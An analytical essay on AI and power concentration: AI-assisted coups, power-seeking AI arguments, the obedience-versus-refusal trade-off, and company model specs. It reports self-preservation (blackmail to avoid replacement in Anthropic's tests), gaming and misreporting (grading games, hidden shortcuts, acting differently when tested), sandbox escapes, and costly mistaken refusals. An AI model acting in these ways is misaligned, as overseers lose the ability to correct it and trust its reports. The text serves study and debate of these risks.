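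This is a good reason to doubt that American or British generals will attempt a coup soon. But a definition like Powell and Thyne's excludes leaders who stay in office and remove the limits on their own power, because nobody unseats them. Davidson calls this an executive coup and thinks mature democracies are much worse at resisting it than at resisting military coups. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

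Coups are rare in democracies partly because their soldiers are human. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and lawmakers got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. Robots that put the president's orders first might have kept the lawmakers out. The rarity of coups in democracies is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a country with an automated army.

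Competition between AI companies is probably better protection. Davidson and his colleagues agree that the risk would be much higher with only one leading project. If several companies have similar models, they can check one another's systems for secret loyalties, and the army can buy from more than one. By Epoch AI's estimates, no leading developer had an overwhelming hardware advantage at the end of 2025.

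A small lead could grow if AI began to do most AI research. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If research sped up tenfold, a three-month delay would leave the public as far behind as a 30-month delay would today. Competition between companies also does little to prevent AI systems from being made openly loyal to a head of state. Five companies could supply the army's robots, and all five could train them to obey the president.

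People already in power would also resist. Ministers, generals and the owners of rival companies would lose their positions in a coup by an AI company, and they could use the courts, the police and the army to prevent it. The US government's forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggests that a state can still overrule an AI company. Nobody knows who will get the chance to seize power, so almost everyone has an interest in preventing anyone from doing it. Davidson and his colleagues hope that powerful people will recognise this and agree on safeguards early.

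Fear of a coup could also make things worse, for example if a politician put allies in charge of AI companies before an opponent could do the same. Resistance only works if it comes in time. Generals who would refuse an illegal order are a strong check while they command human troops. If they accept one batch of obedient robots after another, each with a reasonable military justification, they may have no human troops left by the time they want to refuse.

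These objections make a sudden coup by a company look unlikely as long as several companies have similar models and the government has a human army. They are less reassuring about an elected leader who gradually automates the army and civil service.

### What could make such rule permanent

A coup may not be a permanent disaster. Stead and Hobbs count it as extreme power concentration only if its leaders gain power through AI, disempower a majority, and entrench themselves.

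Another of Forethought's scenarios would probably fail this test. A group of officers gains control of the AI adviser that most of the army relies on, and they have it tell everybody that the coup already has the army's support. AI thus helps the officers take over without a fight, and citizens no longer have a say in government. But the officers' soldiers and officials are still human, so another group of officers could overthrow them, or the country could become so hard to run that they give up. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after people throughout society became dissatisfied with it.

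Reeves does not yet meet all three conditions, because Americans are about 4% of the world's population and Stead and Hobbs are concerned with a majority of people worldwide. He could replace the remaining soldiers, police and officials with loyal AI systems, then use his lead in AI to build weapons that could defeat every other country, including those with nuclear arms. If nobody inside or outside the country could then remove him, he would meet the conditions.

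Entrenchment is the hardest condition to meet, since every dictatorship so far has had weaknesses. For example, coups have removed many dictators. But a ruler with an automated army would no longer depend on generals, so the technology that made it easy to seize power in a coup might also make later coups impossible.

Foreign rivals have brought down many other regimes, by winning wars or by offering a more attractive way of life. A country whose AI kept improving faster than everyone else's could extend its lead each year until no rival could threaten it. Stead and Hobbs add that people might become so dependent on the ruler's AI that they couldn't remove it without losing electricity, hospitals or food deliveries.

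Even the strongest dictators die, and their successors often change course. Stalin's successors released many of his prisoners within a few years of his death. A ruler could instead leave behind AI systems instructed to preserve the same values, and copies of those systems could follow the instructions for centuries. Forethought likewise thinks coup leaders could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future.

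It is much harder to judge whether this would work. The ruler's systems might contain mistakes that nobody could correct, or interpret old instructions in ways the ruler never intended. Two allies who seized power together might quarrel. But a regime wouldn't have to last forever to be terrible. If it lasted 200 years, most of the people who lived under it would never see it end.

### Would secure power make a ruler kinder?

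Davidson and his colleagues fear that a ruler who needed nobody's help could commit atrocities, because people's reluctance to carry out immoral orders has always been a check on power. In August 2026, two writers debated online whether such a ruler would be so bad, imagining one person or a few in control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

The pessimist gave the example of Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrific to the Congolese at the same time. Since he was the same man in both cases, the pessimist argued, the difference must have come from how much power he had over each group. The pessimist also cited India, which had repeated famines under British rule, and credited independence with ending them.

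The optimist replied that Leopold was cruel in order to make money from rubber. On this view, rulers have mostly done harm because they were greedy, afraid of losing power or badly informed. Mao's campaign against sparrows, for example, unintentionally contributed to a famine because the birds had been eating insects that damaged crops. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be rich without exploiting anyone, safe from rivals and able to get honest advice on any question.

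Generosity would also be very cheap. If the ruler's economy were 1,000 times as large as today's world economy, 1% of it would give people ten times what the world produces now. Most people care at least a little about strangers, the optimist argued, and would become better over decades of safety, reflection and criticism that could no longer hurt them. The optimist put the probability of good or very good outcomes at 90 to 99%, and of very bad ones at 1 to 10%.

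The pessimist saw several ways this could go wrong. The United States did not need Native Americans' labour, but that did not protect them from settlers who wanted their land. A ruler with plenty of land might still prefer to fill it with new creatures instead of the people already there. A ruler who sincerely wanted to help could force a religion or ideology on everybody. Rulers also tend to prefer advisers who agree with them, and might ask for an AI that agreed with them too. If several rulers competed, those who spent the least on their subjects would have more left to compete with.

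The optimist is right that no ruler in history has been completely secure, so past dictators are an imperfect guide. For the same reason, there is no direct evidence that security improves rulers, and some of the nearest evidence suggests it doesn't. Oman's rulers seem to have built schools and hospitals partly because they feared a revolt, and a ruler with an automated army would not have that fear. Comfort might not improve a person's character either, just as a three-year-old who could have anything on request probably wouldn't grow up to be wise.

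The optimist's case is also about most people, and someone who seizes control of a country may not be typical. The optimist accepts that sadists and people without empathy are more common among the powerful than in the general population, and is very uncertain about the 1 to 10% estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it could mean a one in 20 chance of a very bad outcome, and nobody could remove the ruler if that happened.

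Although the two writers reached different conclusions, both would prefer that nobody build such an AI, or that it act on human morality instead of one person's orders. The optimist defended rule by one person mainly because it seemed less dangerous than giving millions of people AI that could invent new weapons.

### A human ruler or an AI ruler

It isn't obvious that a human takeover of the world would be better than an AI takeover. Davidson compares the two in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* and leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

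Davidson starts by observing that today's AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people can still gain from selfishness. Developers reward their models for being helpful and kind, and can monitor them far more closely than society monitors a person. He also thinks that an AI is less likely than a human to want revenge or enjoy cruelty, and that an AI clever enough to take over would make fewer disastrous mistakes.

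An AI that took over wouldn't be a typical AI. Suppose that out of 100 possible AI systems, 90 are kinder than most humans, 10 don't care about people at all, and only those 10 would ever seize power. The kindness of the 90 would then have no bearing on what life under an AI ruler would be like. Similarly, people willing to take over a country are probably more ruthless and self-obsessed than average.

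Davidson accepts that this selection effect should make us more worried about AI, because we know much less about the values of future AI systems than about human values. But he thinks the effect is only moderate. Whether an AI seizes power depends largely on whether it respects laws and other people's decisions, and developers could fail to teach it to respect these while still giving it fairly good goals. An AI that wanted everyone to flourish might take over to bring that about.

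One reader on LessWrong, an online forum, was not convinced by *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. The reader pointed out that AI systems often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended, even in simple experiments, and expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise. The reader also argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to end in human extinction, because almost no competent person wants everybody dead. Survivors of a human takeover might eventually build something better, which extinction would make impossible.

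Another reader answered that no human has ever had the power to replace everybody else, and that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed supporters. A ruler with AI companions that were funnier, more loyal and harder-working than any human might not care whether the rest of us survived. The first reader thought most people's desires are about other people, whether for love or obedience, and doubted that AI companions would satisfy those desires.

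The comparison also depends on how developers train future models. Davidson warned that a growing share of training might consist of automated tasks such as programming, which reward a model for succeeding rather than for being kind. Companies now rely much more on this kind of training. That weakens the argument he based on how pleasant the models of early 2025 were, though it gives no reason to think better of a human dictator.

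Human takeover and AI takeover are both worth preventing, but we need to know which would be worse when a safeguard against one makes the other more likely. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the value of the future and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A measure that cut the chance of a human takeover by 10 percentage points would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of an AI takeover by more than 1 point. Some measures should help with both. For example, an auditor who examines a model for a secret loyalty to its maker might also discover that it has goals of its own.

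## When the AI itself seeks power

Reeves could rule through his AI systems only as long as they kept obeying him. To seize a country and hold it, they would have to be very good at gaining power. If their goals differed from his, they could use the same skills against him. Some researchers think this danger goes well beyond systems built for coups, because a capable AI with almost any goal would have a reason to seek power, even if its developers had only asked it to run a warehouse.

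### The argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of instrumental convergence in 2012. He wrote that some things would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Staying switched on is the simplest example, since a robot that has been switched off can't fetch coffee or cure malaria. Money, information and computing power also help with most tasks. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips also has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it were changed to dislike them. Many of these things are forms of power, as Tarsney observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

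Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, built a longer argument around this idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals | 65% |
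| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably bad and permanent | 95% |

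Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two premises look much more likely than they did in 2021, because companies now sell AI agents that complete many hours of skilled work unaided. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would roughly double the result, to about 10%.

Thorstad explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) how instrumental convergence supports the premises about alignment and power-seeking. If power helps with nearly every goal, then misaligned systems will tend to seek power, and it will be hard to find a goal that makes an AI useful without giving it a reason to want power.

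### Why more options usually win

A small example shows why an agent might seek power whatever its goal. Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path ends at outcome A. The right path leads to a junction, from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. We don't know what the agent wants, so we treat each of the four outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite. It goes left if its favourite is A and right otherwise. There is therefore a three in four chance that it takes the path that keeps options open, even though it doesn't care about options for their own sake.

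Now suppose that outcome A is the agent being switched off for good. Most goals then favour staying on.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), without assuming that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. They counted the ways to rearrange whatever values an agent gives the outcomes. If the values are 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to A, B, C and D, and in 18 of these the 10 is on the right-hand side.

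They defined an agent's power in a given position, roughly, as the value of the best result it could reach from there, averaged over the goals it might have. In the example, an agent at A gets 5 on average. An agent at the junction gets 10 in three quarters of cases and 6 in the rest, when the 10 is at A, for an average of 9. The full definition also discounts later rewards and leaves out the value of the agent's current position. The theorem is that if one position offers equivalents of all the options at another, the first gives at least as much power under most rearrangements.

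Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would generally avoid shutdown. They also conjectured that agents that care enough about the future would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. The theorem doesn't prove this much stronger claim, and in the fork example nobody loses anything when the agent turns right.

### How far the argument reaches

Tarsney examined how much of this holds under weaker assumptions. He treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and how likely it can make each one. If one position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If a position improves the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it.

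Most real choices are less clear, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent veto an outcome, after which the other three are equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. Which of these gives an agent the better chance of an outcome it likes depends on how hard it is to please:

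| | Chance with the veto | Chance with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes every outcome except one | 100% | 83% |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. He concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may be of limited use for predicting what agents will do. He adds that it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it wanted would have little use for a veto or a boost. Such power would tempt most agents unless they expected to do very well without it or trying to gain it required great sacrifices.

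In a world with many strong rivals, no agent could hope for that much power, and the theory would be little help in predicting what an agent would do. The theory is more worrying if one AI project pulls far ahead of everyone else, which is also when a small group of people could most easily seize power.

Thorstad is more critical, concluding that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes it in a strong enough form to support the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. That argument requires that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. It isn't enough that they would find power useful. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

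Thorstad also doubts that counting rearranged goals reveals much about real agents. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. Mathematically, someone with the opposite preference has a rearrangement of his preferences, but it isn't a matter of luck that he didn't turn out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, developers train an AI, however imperfectly, to have good goals rather than picking its goals at random.

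He also objects that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose that, in the fork example, we replace outcome A with nine harmless ways of doing nothing, such as counting sheep, none of which the agent can ever leave. Going left is now best for nine of the 12 goals. If agents really chose this way, developers could make them safe by adding plenty of harmless options. It seems more likely that agents would see the nine outcomes as much the same, in which case the number of options was never a good guide to what they would do.

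These seem like good objections to treating the theorem as evidence of catastrophe. Thorstad's reassurance about the goals of real AI systems is weaker. He accepts that simple systems have learned the wrong goals, such as one that was supposed to open chests with keys but learned to collect the keys instead. But he expects systems trained on most of human knowledge to do better. To illustrate this, he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

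This is evidence that the model knew the right answer, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do during a long task if breaking a rule helped it succeed. Failing to prove that AI will seek power also doesn't show that it won't. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### What a takeover would cost, and why companies haven't tried

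Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that power can be useful for a goal without being worth the effort of getting it. She writes that she wants some good romance, and that ruling the universe would probably help if it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that it would be a ridiculous way to go about it. She also imagines AI systems that maximise Amazon's market share more or less legally. People might buy far too much from Amazon, but murdering everyone would never be the best way to sell them more.

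Suppose an AI could get 80% of what it wants by working within the law, while a successful takeover would get it everything and a failed one would get it nothing. It would gain from attempting a takeover only if the chance of success were above 80%. If lawful work would get it only 20%, any chance above 20% would be enough. An AI with modest goals that people already let it achieve therefore has little reason to attempt a takeover. The danger grows if its goals are harder to satisfy, or if people hand over so much control that a takeover becomes easy.

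Grace also tests the argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, and power helps with those goals, so the same reasoning suggests that they should have ended civilisation by now. They cause real problems, but few people consider them a threat to humanity's survival. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much unless AI differs from corporations in some relevant way. The possible differences she suggests include that corporations are made of people who can restrain them, and that they may not be smart or coherent enough to take over.

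AI could weaken all these limits, especially in a company run by copies of one model, with nobody inside to object. So the history of corporations is reassuring about AI systems that work under human managers, but much less so about AI systems that replace the managers.

### When an AI's gain is people's loss

An AI might gain a great deal of power without taking any from us. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that instrumental convergence is mainly about "power to", which an AI could often gain without weakening anyone else. Even "power over" can be legitimate, as when a basketball team agrees to let a good coach run its training. Concluding that people will lose power because AI will gain it therefore confuses two kinds of power.

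Bales distinguishes three things people could lose. Under domination, AI systems would have illegitimate power over what people do. Under incapacitation, people would no longer be able to feed themselves, form friendships and build good lives. Under disenfranchisement, humanity would lose its influence over the direction of civilisation. People could suffer one of these without the others. For example, if AI systems left us the Earth and took the rest of the galaxy, we might live very well on Earth but have no say in most of what happened.

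How much people would lose depends partly on the scope of an AI's goals. A system whose goal is to give good advice on one share trade in the next minute would gain little from acquiring vast power. One whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit or end date, could always use more land and energy. It might take resources that people need to live, even if controlling people was not one of its goals.

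Domination also depends on how capable the AI is. An AI that is too weak can't control people, and one that is strong enough may have little reason to, because it may have nothing to gain from their work and nothing to fear from their resistance. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone. He is unsure that it exists, although an AI that improved gradually might pass through it.

Even then, an AI might do better by trading with people than by using force. War is costly, and people could fight back with the help of AI systems they still controlled. Bales concludes that AI could disempower people in several ways, but that the most radical forms would require AI to become extremely powerful. He finds the case for expecting this speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

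One condition he lists is that people voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems with goals. This has at least begun. Armies already use AI to help choose targets, and companies let it write much of their software, though so far people can usually take the work back.

### What models have done in tests

Developers now test models for signs of overreach and publish many of the results. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models access to the email of fictional firms. Models from several developers attempted blackmail when they learned that an executive planned to replace them, although nobody had told them to protect themselves. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, and knew of no similar case in real use.

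Whether a model thought the situation was real seemed to make a big difference. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the cases in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

Newer models have also broken rules to succeed at their tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites several recent reports of AI systems knowingly doing so. OpenAI and METR published two of these reports in August 2026, both about a hacking incident involving AI agents and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

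Trying to train this behaviour away can make it harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote about shortcuts in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

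Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain them. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In 96% of cases in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

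Suppose a model reaches outside its sandbox in 39% of the scenarios it believes are real and in none of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 92% of scenarios, the testers will measure an overreach rate of about 3.1%, even though the model would behave as badly as ever in real use. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 did this. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, had a similar rate of 3.3% despite presumably voicing less suspicion, which suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. A model might also consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Still, a low overreach rate is less reassuring when the model may know it is being tested.

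These experiments partly support both sides of the argument about instrumental convergence. Extra access is useful for many tasks, and models have sometimes taken it without permission, much as the theory predicts. But a model that takes a file to finish its work is very different from one that would disempower humanity, so the experiments don't answer Thorstad's main objection.

### Christiano's warning

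In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto and said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. He leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Paul Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and that neither ordinary people nor presidents could stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies keep developing AI as fast as they can. He hopes the real figure is lower because governments will slow development down. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said that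 the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. Assuming a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply roughly a 30% chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives within the year.

Much of Christiano's reasoning is about how companies train their models. Training rewards a model for high scores, which it can sometimes get without helping anybody. According to Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*, he worries that models are learning to game the grading. A model that wanted high scores above all could benefit from controlling whoever does the grading and preventing anyone from correcting it. This answers part of Thorstad's criticism, because it gives a reason to expect one particular kind of bad goal instead of treating an AI's goals as random. It doesn't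 show that a model would go as far as a takeover to achieve that goal.

Christiano thinks better grading will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will help solve the problem while they rapidly improve.

He also doubts that companies could easily stop if things went wrong. He thinks their security is too weak to keep a very powerful model from leaking or being stolen, so a company that delayed using its model might only give a thief time to use it first. He therefore wants companies to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

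An AI could turn people against one another, making it harder for governments to respond. Christiano said it could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people with different goals (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut down a dangerous AI, the public might not know whether the AI was really out of control or the government was using that claim as an excuse to seize power. A history of governments abusing AI would make the second explanation easier to believe.

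Nobody can check probabilities like these against past cases, and Christiano finds it hard to say how high the risk is. His forecast is also much more urgent than what most AI researchers expected a few years ago. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. AI has improved quickly since then, and Christiano has worked on this problem for many years, so his warning deserves serious attention even from people who would give much lower probabilities.

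### How institutions could make it worse

Some of the rewards that companies and governments choose for their AI systems could encourage power-seeking. An AI manager rewarded only for profit might discover, as the polluting firm did, that lobbying for a weaker regulator would raise profits, even if nobody had mentioned politics to it. Grace describes a similar danger, in which an AI with the sole objective of maximising a company's revenue might serve the company well for a while, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society.

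Training an AI to win wars could have a similar effect, since deceiving opponents and capturing their resources are good ways to win. An AI that learns these skills in a simulation won't necessarily want to use them elsewhere. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, developers can reward what a system does without knowing why it does it, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that fights well because it follows lawful orders may look just like one that wants to win at any cost.

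Competition gives institutions a reason to accept this danger. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence and each has a 50% chance of losing. Each rates the harm of losing the race at 50 and the harm of losing control of its own AI at 100. Skipping safety tests would raise a country's risk of losing control from 5% to 15%, which adds 10 to its expected harm. It would also reduce the country's chance of losing the race by 30 percentage points, which subtracts 15. Each country therefore does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. If both skip them, each again has a 50% chance of losing the race, but now also has a 15% risk of losing control of its AI.

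The same pressure could lead them to hand decisions over to AI. An army that waits for a person to approve every move may lose to one that lets its AI act at once. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and give leaders less time to think in a crisis. They also cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating decisions about nuclear launches.

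Some people consider the danger of misaligned AI a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would allow the United States to slow down at the critical moment and spend the extra time on safety. This could work if the leader did slow down, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also think it is far from clear that China is racing, and warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

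Competition could also favour power-seeking after companies put AI systems in charge. *How to Count AIs* predicts that AI-run companies that waste their money and computing power will fail, leaving those that manage their resources well and pursue consistent goals. The paper presents this as an advantage, because the surviving companies would respond to fines and lawsuits that threatened their resources. But they would presumably also be good at acquiring resources, and fines deter a company only while courts are strong enough to collect them.

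A power-seeking AI would also have a lot to offer power-seeking people. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who suggested in 2016 that an AI could send copies of itself to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted might think it had gained a weapon and not realize that it was protecting the AI.

The same could happen to a ruler who took over with the help of a misaligned AI. While the AI was weak, it might serve the ruler faithfully because disobedience would get it shut down. As the ruler replaced generals, police and officials with copies of the AI, fewer people would be left who could shut it down, and the ruler would come to depend on it as much as on the people it had replaced.

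## Whom should a powerful AI obey?

An AI that always follows orders is unlikely to seize power for itself, but it will help whoever gives the orders, including someone seizing power. Developers can instead train an AI to refuse some orders. Both the AI and the company that wrote its grounds for refusal then have some control over what people can do with it. This became a practical problem in 2026, when the US government tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its AI, and the company refused.

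### The trouble with obedience

One writer argued online in 2024 that AI safety research could make tyranny easier. Much of this research aims to make AI systems controllable, and governments and large companies will probably control the strongest systems. Perfectly obedient AI would free them from depending on subordinates who might lie, delay or change sides. The writer added that safety research also speeds up AI development, because controllable AI is easier to sell. The writer suggested that researchers consider keeping some of their methods private.

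Several readers replied that uncontrollable AI would also concentrate power, but in the AI itself. One doubted that safety research speeds up AI development much, since at least one company would build more powerful AI as fast as it could anyway. Secrecy might also backfire, because if the company that discovered a method of control kept it private, only its executives could use it.

Another reader thought that almost any technique for giving an AI good values would work even better for making it follow instructions. If so, the people running a powerful AI project will have to choose between the two, and they have little reason to choose an AI that might overrule them. Even if it is possible to build the kind of AI that Korinek and Balwit call socially aligned, few projects may choose to do so.

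Refusal has its own costs, because an AI will sometimes refuse the wrong things. Suppose an army gives its AI systems 100,000 orders a year, of which ten are illegal, and the systems recognise nine of those ten. What happens to the lawful orders depends on how often the systems mistake them for illegal ones:

| Lawful orders refused by mistake | Number of mistaken refusals | Share of all refusals that are right |
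|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 47% |

With 1,000 mistaken refusals a year, the army would almost certainly give its officers a way to override refusals. Officers would get used to using it, and a plotter could use it too.

Allowing an AI to refuse orders also makes it harder to recognise when one is misaligned. Any disobedience by an AI that is supposed to always obey means something has gone wrong. But if an AI may disobey for good reasons, its developers have to judge its reasons, and a clever AI with bad goals could give convincing ones.

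### Four ways to answer the same order

Suppose a president expects to lose an election in three weeks. An emergency law lets the president close public buildings during a security threat, with no exception for polling stations. After a bomb scare in one city, the president orders the AI system that manages government property to close every school and town hall in the country until further notice. Nearly all the polling stations are in these buildings. The courts might overturn the order, but probably not before election day.

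An AI that obeys its operator closes the buildings. This design makes it clear who is responsible and keeps the AI from imposing its own politics on the country. But voters usually hold a president responsible through elections. Human staff would probably have seen what the order meant, and some would have leaked it or refused. Singular loyalty is the extreme version of this design. Even a milder version needs a rule about who the operator is, because the election commission might use the same system and tell it to keep the buildings open.

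An AI that obeys the law would be harder to misuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for, but refuse to break the law for them. They want these agents to comply with a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Older proposals for building law into software involved translating statutes into code. Today's models can read and reason about statutes directly, so developers could train them to comply with laws as written.

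Such an AI would refuse to hack the voting machines or arrest the other candidate. But the president in the example has used a power that the law does grant. The AI might still conclude that the constitution guarantees an election and that a court would overturn the order, but it would need a threshold for how likely illegality must be before it refuses. If it refused whenever it saw a 10% chance, it would hold up a lot of ordinary government business, and if it refused only above 90%, the president would need just a respectable legal argument. A ruler with a loyal parliament could also change the law, and the AI would then follow the new one. The main advantage of this design is that the rules come from a public process rather than from a company.

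Built-in values would let the AI consider the purpose of the order. It could notice that a bomb scare in one city is a poor reason to close every school in the country, and that the closures would prevent a vote the president would lose. But postponing an election is sometimes right. New York was holding primary elections on 11 September 2001 when terrorists attacked the World Trade Center, and officials stopped the voting and held it again two weeks later. An AI that refused to help them would have been wrong. Telling the two cases apart takes political judgment, which the AI would have learned from training designed by a private company. The company might unintentionally train it to be more suspicious of one party than another. If most ministries used the same model, that bias would affect the whole government.

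Lastly, the AI could act only when several parties consent. American crews already need two officers to launch a land-based nuclear missile. In the example, the AI might need approval from the president, the head of the election commission and a senior judge. Suppose each of them has a 90% chance of approving a proper order and a 10% chance of approving an improper one, and that they decide independently:

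| Approvals needed | Proper order goes ahead | Improper order goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person's | 90% | 10% |
| Two out of three | 97% | 2.8% |
| All three | 73% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three people to approve an order stops nearly all improper orders but also more than a quarter of proper ones, which could be disastrous in a real emergency. Requiring any two of the three to approve stops more improper orders and fewer proper ones than relying on one person. These results assume that the three judge independently. If the president appointed the other two for their loyalty, three approvals may protect little better than one person's. Whoever maintains the software that checks for the approvals could also remove the check.

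Developers can combine these designs. An AI could obey its operator in everyday matters, refuse plainly illegal orders, and wait for several approvals before doing anything that affects an election.

### What the companies have written down

Anthropic relies heavily on built-in values. It has blocked its AI, Claude, from some tasks outright, such as making biological weapons, and it trains Claude to follow a "constitution". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes both measures in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), its ruling on the company's dispute with the military. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the court that this training makes Claude follow principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respecting privacy and political freedom.

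Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude may refuse a task as a conscientious objector but should not lie, sabotage work or resist shutdown. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the person is using a fair process, whether courts and elections can still hold them to account, and whether the action is open or secret. By that standard, it should refuse to close the polling stations.

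However, Anthropic wrote this version for its general models, and some specialised ones don't fully follow it. The company can also rewrite the constitution whenever it likes and train the next model on the new text. Instructing Claude to refuse improper requests from Anthropic usefully protects against a rogue employee, but protects much less against the people who decide its instructions.

In its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI mostly ranks whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products with the model, then instructions from users. In the late 2025 version, OpenAI ruled out goals such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources, and said models should not act as enforcers of law or morality. It also prohibited using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes, so they should probably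 refuse the president's order too.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

All three companies therefore want people to be able to switch their models off, which makes a refusal much weaker than a veto. If Claude refused to close the polling stations, the president's staff could shut it down and use a more obedient model, or send out the notices themselves. The refusal would still do some good, because either option would take time and more people would learn of the plan. It would do less good if every ministry had a more obedient model ready to use.

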